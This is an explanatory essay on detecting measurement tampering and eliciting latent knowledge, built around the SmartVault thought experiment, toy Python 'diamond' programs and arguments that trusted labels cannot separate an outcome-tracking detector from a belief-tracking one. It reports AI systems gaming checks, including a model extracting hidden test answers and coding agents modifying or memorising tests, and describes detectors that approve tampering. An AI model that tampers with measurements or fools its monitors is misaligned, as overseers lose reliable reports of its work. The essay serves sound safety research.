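# Why tampering detectors cannot generalise to unlabelled hard cases without assumptions about inductive bias

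## What a tampering detector is asked to do

Measurement tampering detection is the AI safety problem of deciding, when checks on an AI system's task come back positive, whether the task went well or the system's actions only made the checks come back positive. A tampering detector is a classifier meant to make this decision. Developers can train one on easy cases, where people can work out for themselves what happened, but they need it for hard cases, where people cannot. It is far from obvious that good performance on the easy cases will carry over to the hard ones.

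Developers often cannot observe the thing they want. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, works well in a board game because the rules settle who won. For most other work, the reward has to rest on a stand-in, such as whether a function passes its tests rather than whether it always behaves correctly. The *outcome* is what people care about, and a *measurement* is an observable check meant to indicate it. *Measurement tampering* means making measurements indicate a good outcome that did not occur, as when a coding model forces the unit tests to pass without finishing the program. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term a little more strictly, requiring that the system subvert several measurements at once and that the measurements be sturdy enough not to all fail together by accident.

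### The SmartVault

The recurring diamond example in this literature comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system called the SmartVault controls a building full of sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. It contains a model that takes camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure tries many sequences and executes one whose predicted footage looks good to people. A person can follow some of these sequences, but others are much too complicated, and one of those might swap the diamond for a replica or make the camera show a false picture. The footage would look just as good, yet a model that correctly predicts the false picture must have taken the interference into account somewhere in its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem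 of training a model to report what it knows in this sense, including facts its trainers cannot check.

Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors, such as cameras, as a precaution, but decline to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system may find plans that defeat them all. They also dislike the prospect of people continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the same AI that guards it.

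### The diamond programs

Roger and colleagues turned the thought experiment into a dataset of short Python programs. Each program creates a vault, which is a list holding one `Diamond` object, and then runs two stretches of code on it, labelled "protector" and "robber". Three print statements at the end serve as measurements, giving the greatest shine and hardness of anything in the vault and a text description of the contents. A diamond has shine 5 and hardness 5 and prints as "Diamond", so those are the good readings. The outcome is good if a `Diamond` object is still in the list after both stretches have run.

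Here is a program of the easy kind, with comments added:

```python
vault = Vault(items=[Diamond()])   # one diamond inside
# protector: no action
# robber:
vault.pop()                        # removes the last item
# measurements:
print(vault.max_shine())           # good reading: 5
print(vault.max_hardness())        # good reading: 5
print(vault)                       # good reading: mentions "Diamond"
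```

The robber's single line of code removes the diamond from the vault, and all three readings turn bad. Without that line, the diamond stays and all three readings are good. The measurements agree with the outcome in both cases, which anyone who reads a little Python can confirm.

The next program ends with the same three print statements:

```python
vault = Vault(items=[Diamond()])
# protector:
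vault.max_shine = lambda _: 5      # shine now reads 5 whatever is inside
vault.insert(HardRock(), 0)        # a rock as hard as a diamond, at the front
vault.__repr__ = lambda _: "Vault(items=[Diamond()])"   # a fixed description
# robber:
stolen = vault.pop()               # removes the diamond, at the back
```

The diamond is gone, but all three readings are good. The hardness method still works, but it is measuring the rock. The other two readings come from overwritten methods that would give the same result for an empty vault. This listing is schematic. The programs in the dataset are longer and include loops, decoys and conditional theft. They stand in for cases that nobody can trace, though a patient programmer could still trace most of them.

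### Trusted and untrusted cases

In general, each case has an input *x* (the actions, plus any observations of the situation), several yes-or-no measurements *m*₁, …, *m*ₖ, and an outcome *y*. The *trusted set* contains easy cases in which people can be confident that every measurement equals *y*. The *untrusted set* is wider and harder. Its measurements are recorded but do not always match the outcome, which is unknown. A case in which all measurements look good is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it did not. Roger and colleagues use these terms instead of "true positive" and "false positive", which describe whether a classifier's guess was correct rather than what happened in the vault.

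For the diamond data they wrote 29 easy templates for actions and 76 hard ones, and chose the easy ones so that the readings are never good when the diamond is missing. Trusted programs use only easy templates; untrusted programs mix both kinds. The training data holds 5,000 trusted programs, half of them with the diamond still there and half without, and 20,000 untrusted ones in these proportions:

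| Kind of case | Diamond still there? | Measurements | Share of untrusted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | Yes | All good | 40% |
| Fake positive | No | All good | 10% |
| Negative | Almost always no | All bad | 35% |
| Inconsistent | Almost always no | Some good, some bad | 15% |

The researchers have the outcome labels for the untrusted programs because they can inspect the list after each one runs. They hide these labels from the detectors during training, but use them to grade the results and to train a comparison model that indicates what a detector could achieve with full information. These labels would not exist outside the laboratory.

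A split of this kind could arise naturally. Developers often train a system first to imitate human demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. During the imitation phase, people understand what the system does and can rule out tampering, so these cases can be trusted. After reinforcement learning, its behaviour may become hard to understand, and tampering may or may not occur. The diamond programs involve no such training. People wrote the tampering by hand, and no AI had anything to gain from it, so Roger and colleagues call their datasets toy versions of the problem.

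### The predictor, the detector and the score

A detector can build on a *predictor*, a model trained to predict the measurements from the input alone. Developers can train it on every case, trusted or not, because measurements are always available. For the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues used a small code model with 350 million parameters, which learned to predict the readings well, even on hard programs. To predict three good readings for the second listing above, the model must internally represent something about what the overwritten methods do. The researchers hope it also represents whether the diamond is in the list. They tried to build datasets in which it would, but admit that no simple test can confirm this.

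The *detector* is the classifier that should determine, when the measurements look good, whether the outcome really occurred. It can be a fine-tuned copy of the predictor or a *probe*, a small, usually linear classifier whose input is a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on its way to an output). Either way, it gives each case a score *s*(*x*), and a higher score should mean the outcome is more likely to be real.

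The usual yardstick is the *Real vs Fake AUROC*. Draw one real positive and one fake positive at random; the AUROC is the probability that the real one gets the higher score:

AUROC = P( *s*(real positive) > *s*(fake positive) )

Suppose a detector gives two real positives scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two fake positives scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The real positive scores higher in three of the four real-fake pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score fake positives above real ones. Computing AUROC doesn't require a cut-off score, but using the detector in practice would.

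The task excludes cases with bad readings because a system rewarded for good readings will, if anything, produce bad work that looks good. Good work that looks bad earns less reward, but this does little harm because it pushes the system towards work that is sound and also looks sound. A detector that only reports whether all measurements look good will be right about every trusted case, because there the measurements equal the outcome. But it cannot tell the untrusted positives apart, since they all look good, so its AUROC on them is 0.5.

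### Tampering in current systems

In 2021 the SmartVault was a thought experiment about future systems, but by 2026 evaluators were facing a cruder form of the same difficulty in their ordinary work. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if METR counts such attempts as failures, over 270 hours if it counts them as successes, and 71 hours if it discards them, with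 a confidence interval for the last figure of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

Much of this cheating went around the checks and left them intact, so it only partly fits the definition of tampering. Other cases fit better. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "test-oracle tampering" as one of the shortcuts open to coding agents, in which the agent changes the tests or expected results used to judge its work. *Truthgate* (2026) cites an experiment with coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so every pass is a fake positive. Frontier models often passed them anyway, sometimes by modifying the tests. In *SpecBench* (2026), researchers showed agents one set of tests and held out another. The gap between the two pass rates grew with task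 complexity, and some agents had stored the visible tests in a lookup table. The gap was smaller for stronger models, which is encouraging if held-out tests still catch those models' cheating.

In all these examples, people could tell what had happened after some work. METR worries about the point when people no longer can. It writes that far less misbehaviour in future models might mean they have learned to evade detection.

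### Why people cannot simply label the hard cases

Roger and colleagues deliberately leave correctly labelled fake positives out of the training data, though adding some would be an obvious remedy. If a person inspects a case to label it, their judgement is in effect one more measurement, and a system that can fool three sensors may be able to fool the person too. Someone could instead build the fakes and so know the truth in advance, but people may be unable to build fakes that resemble the hard cases and still understand them well enough to vouch for the labels. Both reasons are weaker for partial tampering, where some readings are false and others reveal the theft. The researchers concede this and say they excluded such cases from the trusted set mostly for simplicity.

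Christiano and colleagues are less strict about the easy cases, which in their scenario may include clumsy tampering that any viewer would notice. They also consider a cleverer source of labels, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and afterwards records what really happened. If the camera software has a hundred flaws that a human could find, the operator might exploit the ninth while the observer checks only the three others they thought of and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label is then correct where the observer's would have been wrong, so a detector that just reproduces the observer's opinion is penalised in training.

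A detector that looks for all hundred flaws could do as well as any other on every staged case, but it would still miss an attack that relies on something no human understands. The report's example is an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a quirk of its transistors, under conditions that look innocuous to people. Staged tampering is useful because it makes the trusted set larger, but the added cases are again ones that people understand.

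AI assistants might widen human understanding further. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that honest and capable assistants exist. But they object that teaching people everything a predictor has learned from its data could take much more computation than training the predictor did. They want a method that needs only a little more computation than the training itself.

So at least two detectors can match every available label and disagree on the hard cases, because one tracks the diamond itself and the other tracks what a person would conclude about it. If training produces the first, the labels can't be the reason. The reason must be *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learning procedure prefer one rule over another that fits the training data equally well. Examples include a preference for simpler rules and a tendency to reuse features that a model already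 computes. Christiano and colleagues, who want a method that works even in the worst case, concluded that better data would not be enough. Developers would also have to deliberately add a bias towards the right detector, for instance through a regulariser, an extra term in training that penalises unwanted solutions.

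## The two detectors that agree on every trusted case

Both detectors use the same predictor, so telling them apart exactly requires an account of how the predictor and a person each infer the state of the vault. Christiano and colleagues give a deliberately simple account, a test case in which each does so with a Bayes net.

### The Bayes-net test case

A Bayes net is a diagram of how facts depend on one another, with rules for their probabilities. Each fact is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. In a small net for the vault, "robber gets in" might point to "diamond leaves the vault", which might point to "camera shows an empty pedestal". Together, the rules give a probability to every complete story of what happened.

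Inference means fixing the observed nodes and computing what they imply for the rest. For example, an empty pedestal on camera makes a break-in more probable, even though the arrows run the other way. Inference can be very hard because it involves searching for stories that would explain the observations, whereas generating random stories is easy because one can start at the top of the net and work down.

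The predictor's net has a node for the action sequence, nodes for the first and second parts of the video, and many others. These others may be as high-level as whether the diamond is in the room or as low-level as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video, infers everything else, and outputs a probability distribution over the second part. If its prediction depends on interference with the camera, at least one of the inferred nodes reflects that interference.

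The person has a different net, made of familiar concepts. They look at the actions and both parts of the video, infer the values of their own nodes, and use the relevant ones to answer "is the diamond still there?" Their answers are the training labels. The detector, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, is an extra output attached to the predictor, with access to everything the predictor has computed.

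No real network will look quite like this. Christiano and colleagues expect a trained model to mix many kinds of reasoning, including crude heuristics. But they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, and a predictor that uses a Bayes net is at least possible. They also think messier systems will probably do something similar some of the time, and they doubt that the added complexity would make honest answers easier to get.

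### Translating and re-inferring

The *outcome tracker*, which the ELK report calls the direct translator, translates the nodes that the predictor has inferred into the person's concepts. Suppose the predictor has a node for every position in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. The person has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The translator searches the positions for the diamond and picks the value that covers its position. The detector bases its answer on that value and does not use what the camera will show.

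The *belief tracker*, or human simulator, takes much less from the predictor: the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part. It runs the person's inference on these in the person's net. This gives what the person would believe after watching that video, whereas the outcome tracker gives what the person ought to believe given everything the predictor has inferred.

Christiano and colleagues write both detectors as code for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while the inhabitants see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that drifts diagonally. The outcome tracker computes the probability that this object is at a certain place by adding up the probabilities of all the cell histories that contain the pattern there. The belief tracker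 extracts the block counts from each history, runs the inhabitants' inference on the counts, and averages the answers.

The same definitions carry over to the vault. Let *w* be a possible history of the vault and P(*w* | *x*) the probability the predictor gives it for input *x*. Let *d*(*w*) be 1 if the diamond is still there at the end of *w* and 0 if it isn't, and let *h*(*w*) be the probability that a person would give to the diamond being there after seeing the actions and footage in *w*. Then, summing over all histories:

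Outcome tracker: *s*(*x*) = Σ P(*w* | *x*) · *d*(*w*)

Belief tracker: *s*(*x*) = Σ P(*w* | *x*) · *h*(*w*)

In a trusted case, the person is confident and right, so *h*(*w*) equals *d*(*w*) in every history that matters, and the two scores are the same.

Writing *d*(*w*) assumes that the predictor's histories determine whether there is a diamond in the vault. Christiano and colleagues have no general method for such translations and no proof that they always exist, so they limit themselves to questions with unambiguous answers. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly theft, but they leave out borderline cases such as replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

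They sketch what translation might mean when a human concept is mistaken. Suppose the person explains influenza by miasma, or bad air, and the predictor's net contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill from a virus after a party, the outcome tracker should report miasma, because the pattern the person calls miasma has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests, it should not. In their view, though, a wrong answer about miasma would not be a clear failure, since the person's concept is too vague to settle the right answer.

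### The case where they part

The table below compares the detectors in four cases. The camera provides the only measurement, and the person trusts good footage when they can't follow the actions.

| Case | What happens | Footage shows | Outcome tracker | Belief tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, diamond present | A steel door shuts and the robber gives up | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| Easy, diamond absent | The robber walks in and takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
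| Hard real positive | Actions too complicated for anyone to follow keep the robber out | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| Hard fake positive | Actions too complicated for anyone to follow give the camera a false picture while the robber takes the diamond | Diamond | Gone | Safe |

The detectors give different answers only in the last row. The third row is just as hard to follow, but they agree on it because the person happens to be right. They disagree on hard cases only when the person is wrong, and the trusted set excludes those cases by design.

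On hard positives like these, the outcome tracker would have a Real vs Fake AUROC of 1, while the belief tracker would have 0.5 because it gives real and fake cases the same score. But nobody can compute either figure without knowing which hard positives are fake.

The difference matters because the SmartVault searches for plans that get a good verdict. With the outcome tracker, it rejects the plan in the last row. The belief tracker gives that plan the same verdict as the one in the third row. The SmartVault will therefore tamper with the camera, which the detector was meant to prevent, whenever that is the easier way to produce good footage.

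### Measurement trackers and ordinary errors

A *measurement tracker*, which reports only whether all measurements look good, would fill in the table exactly as the belief tracker does. The two differ when a person can tell that a good reading is misleading. If a robber holds a photograph of the diamond up to the lens in plain view, the picture may still pass as good, but anyone who watched the whole video would know not to trust it. The belief tracker then outputs "gone", while the measurement tracker outputs "safe".

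The choice of trusted set determines which of these detectors fit the training data. A measurement tracker would misclassify the clumsy tampering among Christiano and colleagues' easy cases, but it fits Roger and colleagues' trusted programs perfectly. The detectors also disagree on the second diamond program, with its overwritten methods. A programmer who reads the code can tell that the diamond has gone, so a detector that tracks this programmer's beliefs would report the theft despite three good readings.

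A numerical example from Christiano and colleagues shows how much all three detectors can disagree. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in memory, which looks innocent but can corrupt the camera's picture. For these sequences the predictor, which has learned the mechanism, assigns a 1% chance to the SmartVault stopping the robber and a 49% chance to a faked picture, so the footage will look good about half the time. A person who notices the memory accesses doesn't see their significance. They assign a 1% chance each to a faked picture and a successful defence, so after seeing good footage they consider each 50% likely.

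The outcome tracker therefore scores these sequences at 0.01, and the measurement tracker scores them at 0.5. The belief tracker scores them at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is lower than the measurement tracker's score because people know that cameras can mislead, but it is still 25 times too high.

A detector that is merely inaccurate makes mistakes on easy cases too, so developers can find them by testing it on trusted cases held out of training, and more data will usually help. The belief tracker can pass every such test because it errs only when the person is mistaken. Adding more cases in which the person is right does not correct these errors.

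Showing the person more data may not help either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its laser-ranging data to both an AI system and a human operator. The operator can't make out shapes and distances from a cloud of raw points, so a belief tracker modelled on this operator would miss obstacles that are clear in the data.

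### Limits of the outcome tracker

The outcome tracker also makes mistakes, because it translates the predictor's picture of the vault, which can be wrong. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss people who stage tampering and label it themselves. An operator may think of a trick that fools even the predictor, and then training will penalise the outcome tracker for a faithful translation.

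Friedl and colleagues make this point by distinguishing truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable given its observations. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from the readings of a station whose wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If the system learns about the fault, it should ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other readings. The estimate may be wrong, but reporting it is honest. They also prove that honest answers become truthful when the system is capable enough and has enough information. They assume that the system's model and the real world have the same variables, so they do not address the translation that the outcome tracker has to perform.

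People can therefore ask that a detector never give an answer the predictor knows is wrong. Christiano and colleagues don't define "knows" formally. They find it convincing that a model knows an answer is wrong if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model correctly predicts the consequences of the event that the answer rules out. A predictor easily meets this standard if it predicts good footage because a replica will be standing on the pedestal.

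### Lying, and the name "human simulator"

The belief tracker's answer in the last row of the table needn't involve any wish to deceive, although it looks like a lie. The predictor's nodes represent the theft, but the detector doesn't read them. The answer is still dishonest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, which doesn't depend on motives, because it differs from what the system's own model makes most probable. A search of the network for a plan to mislead people might not find one.

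"Human simulator" is an unfortunate name, and some readers of the ELK report have objected to it. It suggests a detector that aims to please people, or one that uses a model of a person to work out what that person would say. The belief tracker might instead reason about the footage directly, with much the same concepts as a person, and so reach the same conclusions. Even if it aimed to answer correctly, it would then fail on hard cases because, like people, it wouldn't understand what was going on. On this view, developers should worry less about what the detector is trying to do and more about whether it gets its answers from the predictor.

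The objection seems right about the mechanism. The formula for the belief tracker specifies the person's conclusion, *h*(*w*), but not how the detector computes it. The detector could literally simulate the person. A predictor already needs a good model of any people in the world it predicts, and Christiano and colleagues expect a detector trained together with the predictor to reuse that model. They concentrate on a detector that does the human-style reasoning itself because that case is more general.

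How a detector reaches its answers affects its behaviour when the labels contain mistakes. A detector that literally simulated the labeller would reproduce those mistakes, whereas one that assessed the cases independently might not. If the labels are perfect, the two behave identically in training.

Friedl and colleagues object to the name for a different reason. The evaluator need not be human, so they prefer "evaluation simulator". In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. It may learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and the difference won't show until the model is given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to catch. An automatic test suite could take the engineer's place.

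### Rivals in between

Two detectors are enough to state the problem, but many more fit the same labels. Christiano and colleagues mention a silly one, a rule that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it outputs "banana". They ignore such rules because they expect ordinary regularisation to remove them. Other detectors are trivial variations, such as belief trackers whose nets differ slightly from the person's but give the same answers on the trusted set. Rivals that get some of the hard cases right are more worrying.

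The most important of these comes from the ELK report. It keeps the person's net but does the best inference it can within it, without a real person's oversights. This is the detector that checks for all hundred camera flaws when a trusted operator stages tampering. Perfect inference is infeasible because a single encrypted message could defeat it, but the detector doesn't need it. If the predictor was right that the footage would look fine, it must have identified the flaw the operator used, and a detector with comparable computing power should find that flaw too. If the predictor missed the flaw, the outcome tracker also gets the case wrong. Staged tampering therefore gives the outcome tracker no advantage over this rival.

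The two detectors disagree on an attack that depends on something missing from the person's net, like memory corruption caused by an obscure property of transistors. The rival then has to explain the actions in human terms. It may conclude that an operator could have found such a sequence only by luck and would have noticed nothing, so the right label is "safe". Christiano and colleagues admit that such luck is far too improbable to be the best explanation. But no training case contains anything so improbable, and they find it quite plausible that the detector would generalise in this way. If people first learn more about transistors, perhaps with help from AI assistants, the rival can use their improved net, and the detectors then disagree on attacks that depend on whatever people still don't understand.

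Some intermediate rivals do not depend on the limits of human understanding. *ELK Proposal* describes a design in which the predictor has to do part of its thinking through a simulated human net. Telling this simulated person the truth was meant to be the most efficient way to use their reasoning. The post credits Evan Hubinger with a counterexample, in which the system works out what extra, imaginary cameras would show and passes those pictures to the simulated person. The pictures are accurate and would expose a false image on the one real camera, but if an attack would have fooled the extra cameras too, the simulated person still concludes that the diamond is safe.

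Another counterexample in the same post translates faithfully whenever a human could have understood the situation unaided and does something else otherwise. According to the post, training is unlikely to produce this rule because it amounts to checking whether a case could have come from the training data.

Christiano and colleagues describe a rival that outputs "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that the person will believe it is. This can save a lot of computation. Suppose a very competent robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that the person won't believe there was a theft, though the theft is still undecided. The rival can output "safe" at that point, while an outcome tracker would still have to determine what the robber does.

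The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a rival detector that could appear to use the predictor's knowledge. One idea for discouraging belief trackers is to reward detectors whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The rival earns this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It picks one of the stories that the person would consider compatible with the footage and answers as if that story were true. Where the person would be evenly split, it answers "safe" about half the time and "gone" the other half, regardless of where the diamond is.

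A detector that catches a few fakes that had fooled people is not necessarily the outcome tracker. It may instead track what a cleverer person, or a person with more cameras, would believe. In that case, a planner that searches widely enough may still find cases the detector gets wrong.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which still uses the names "direct translator" and "human simulator", trains a language model under many levels of oversight quality, tells the model which level applies, and in deployment asks for the answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator took part in training, so the model has to extrapolate from weaker ones. It could extrapolate to what is true, or to what a somewhat better evaluator would believe.

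## The argument, its premises and what has been proved

The belief tracker and its better-informed relatives can pass every test that developers are able to set with trusted cases. The argument that labels cannot rule them out has five premises:

1. Labels exist only for trusted cases.
2. In every trusted case, the person's belief matches the outcome.
3. In some hard cases, the person's belief and the outcome differ.
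4. The model in training can express both the outcome tracker and the belief tracker.
5. Training selects a detector only by how well it fits the labels.

Labels exist only where belief and outcome agree, so the belief tracker and the outcome tracker fit them equally well. The model can express either, and if training depends only on fit, it may return either one. If it returns the belief tracker, the developers won't find out before a hard case goes wrong, and they may not find out afterwards.

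Real training always has some inductive bias, so premise 5 is not meant to describe it. The premise serves to show that if a method reliably produces the outcome tracker while the other four premises hold, it must do so because of its inductive bias and not its labels.

### Equal fit leaves the odds unchanged

Bayes' rule makes the first part of the argument exact. Let *D* be the labels on the trusted cases, O the hypothesis that labels follow the outcome, and B the hypothesis that they follow the person's belief. Then:

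P(O | *D*) / P(B | *D*) = [P(*D* | O) / P(*D* | B)] × [P(O) / P(B)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, which compare the two hypotheses after the labels are observed. The last bracket is the prior odds, which compare them beforehand. The middle bracket is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well they predicted the labels. In trusted cases, both hypotheses predict the same label with the same confidence, so this ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

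Suppose the prior odds are 3 to 1 in favour of O, and both hypotheses give each correct label a probability of 0.99. The odds are still 3 to 1 after ten labels or 5,000. The labels do lower the odds of rules that predict them less well. If a rule gives every label a probability of 0.5, its odds relative to either tracker fall by a factor of 1.98 with each label, or about 926 after ten labels.

The prior odds here stand for a neural network's inductive bias, including any that comes from its architecture or starting weights, although networks do not literally apply Bayes' rule. The formula shows only that no number of trusted labels will change these odds, and it does not give their value.

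### Errors under opposite labellings

The second result concerns mistakes. Take a region of hard cases and two ways of labelling them that disagree everywhere, so that whenever one label is "safe" the other is "gone". A detector that has to answer "safe" or "gone" agrees with exactly one labelling in each case. Hence:

error rate under one labelling + error rate under the other = 1

In a set of 100 hard fake positives, the outcome labels are all "gone" and the labels a person would give are all "safe". If a detector outputs "gone" for 70 of them, its error rate is 0.3 under the outcome labels and 0.7 under the person's. Tossing a coin gives about 0.5 under both, and no detector can guarantee less than 0.5 under both. Even with more trusted cases, a learner can do well under one set of labels only by doing badly under the other, so its success depends on which set its inductive bias favours.

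Similarly, when the labellings swap real and fake positives, their AUROCs sum to 1, with ties counted as half. This is because one AUROC is the probability that a member of the first group outscores a member of the second, and the other is the probability of the reverse. In the earlier example, real positives with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and fake ones with 0.7 and 0.2 gave an AUROC of 0.75. Swapping the real and fake pairs would give 0.25 for the same scores.

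Such a swap is more extreme than the SmartVault story, because people would have to mistake every successful defence for a theft and every theft for a successful defence. In the usual story, people accept all the hard positives, so by their labels there are no fakes and an AUROC against those labels is undefined. The swap shows what a detector can guarantee when any labelling of the hard cases is possible.

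### Uncertainty about the world and about the labels

The code of each diamond program determines what happens when it runs, so a predictor that traced Python perfectly would always predict correctly whether a `Diamond` object was still in the list at the end. In many other learning problems, such as predicting whether a patient will recover, nobody knows the right answer for a new case until later.

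Even so, the trusted labels would not determine what a "good" label means. It might mean that the object is in the list, that all three readings are good, or that a programmer who skimmed the code would expect the diamond to be there. Knowing more about Python does not reduce this uncertainty about which concept the labels refer to.

The SmartVault involves both kinds of uncertainty. The predictor may be unable to predict whether the robber will get past the door, and better data about doors and robbers would help. But a belief tracker attached to a perfect predictor would still classify the replica as genuine.

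The developers know that the concept they mean is the diamond, but they have no set of labels that conveys this. They must convey it in some other way or rely on the learner to settle on it unprompted. They are still in a better position than someone looking for an unknown pattern in nature, because much of what they have to assume concerns their own model and training method, which they can study.

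### The theorems of Friedl and colleagues

Friedl and colleagues prove versions of the argument using causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram is a Bayes net with two additional kinds of node, one for an agent's decisions and one for the resulting utility (here, the training reward). Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe, and arrows into the utility show what the reward depends on. In their weather example, sunshine influences the instrument readings, but the developers have no direct record of it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, and nobody can grade an answer about sunshine by whether the sun was actually shining.

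A distributional shift changes the probabilities of some variables, as when the weather reports start coming from a hotter country. In this framework, an agent is a rule that gives a policy for every possible shift. It is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if the policy it gives for each one is optimal. Agents include systems that only answer questions, so a tampering detector can count as one.

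Their Theorem 4.1, mentioned above, gives the conditions under which honest answers are also truthful. The agent's observations must be enough to single out the true value. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time fails this condition, since even a perfect referee will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. The agent must also be capable enough to use what it observes. A referee with infallible linesmen will still make wrong calls if he believes they have taken bribes.

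The proof uses a result by Richens and Everitt, which implies that an agent whose policies are close to optimal under every shift must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment. As the agent's policies get closer to optimal, the probability it assigns to the true value approaches 1. Once that probability passes one half, the true value is the agent's best guess. The result holds for almost all environments of a restricted type, those with a single decision that affects only the agent's own reward.

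Correct labels on trusted cases reward the behaviour that developers want, because an agent that earns reward for true answers does best by giving its honest best guess. But the same labels can reward other behaviour just as much.

Lemma 1 states this for goals in general. Suppose two goals, expressed as utility functions, have the same optimal policies on every training distribution, but on some other distribution every policy that is optimal for the second goal is very bad for the first. Suppose also that training may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. Then training may output an agent that pursues the second goal. The proof uses an agent that understands its environment correctly and pursues the second goal everywhere. On the training distributions, its policies are also optimal for the first goal, so it is robustly capable there, and by assumption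 training may output it.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to an evaluator who grades the answers. One utility function rewards the answer that is most probably true, and the other rewards the answer the evaluator would give. The two functions are indistinguishable in training if the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions, but they differ on any other distribution where the evaluator makes mistakes. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then output the evaluation simulator (the belief tracker) instead of an honest agent.

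The theorem depends on its definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The theorem starts from developers who cannot rule out any robustly capable agent, and shows that the evaluation simulator is one of these agents. This is worth proving because one might have hoped that perfect feedback would exclude the simulator, but it does not show how any real training method behaves. If developers knew that their method favoured honest agents, their strategy would not be indifferent in this sense, and the theorem would not apply.

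The paper's abstract states the result more broadly than the proof supports, claiming that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. Even if the feedback depends only on the agent's answers, the algorithm that uses it can favour some internal mechanisms over others. If it always happened to favour honest agents, training would always produce one, even if the developers could not explain why.

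Theorem 5.1 reaches a stronger conclusion about an evaluator who makes *learnable* mistakes during training, meaning that in some cases the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. Every robustly capable agent must then be an evaluation simulator, because matching the evaluator earns more reward. Unpredictable mistakes do not have this effect. If an evaluator presses the wrong button at random in one case out of fifty, the best prediction of the verdict is still the truth.

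These results assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment. They also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only because it observes too little. Both assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice, since every human question already has a counterpart inside the agent. Even so, they don't rule out the evaluation simulator. Without shared variables, it might be unclear what would count as an honest answer.

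Friedl and colleagues argue that economic mechanisms for rewarding honesty do not solve the problem, because they work on agents with fixed goals, in situations where the reward is actually on offer. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you, but this depends on the auctioneer handing over the object. Scoring rules for forecasters similarly need the event to be settled so that someone can compute the score. Developers need a detector that stays honest in cases where nobody will ever settle the question or reward the answer.

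### Goodman, Mitchell and the no-free-lunch theorems

The general point is much older than AI safety. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue". Roughly, a thing is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two generalisations predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the problem of saying which generalisations evidence supports, and why.

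A belief tracker resembles "grue" in that it matches the intended concept in every case people have been able to check and departs from it in others. The obvious objection to "grue" is that it is an artificial predicate with a date built into it. That objection does not apply to the belief tracker, because what a person would conclude from the footage is a natural thing for a detector to track, and the labels themselves came from such conclusions. A general preference for natural concepts would therefore rule out "grue" more easily than the belief tracker.

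Tom Mitchell gave the machine-learning version in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). A program that keeps every possible rule consistent with its examples, and classifies a new case only if all these rules agree, will never classify anything new. For every rule that gives one answer in the new case, another gives the opposite answer there and matches it everywhere else. To classify new cases, the program needs some basis for choosing between consistent rules.

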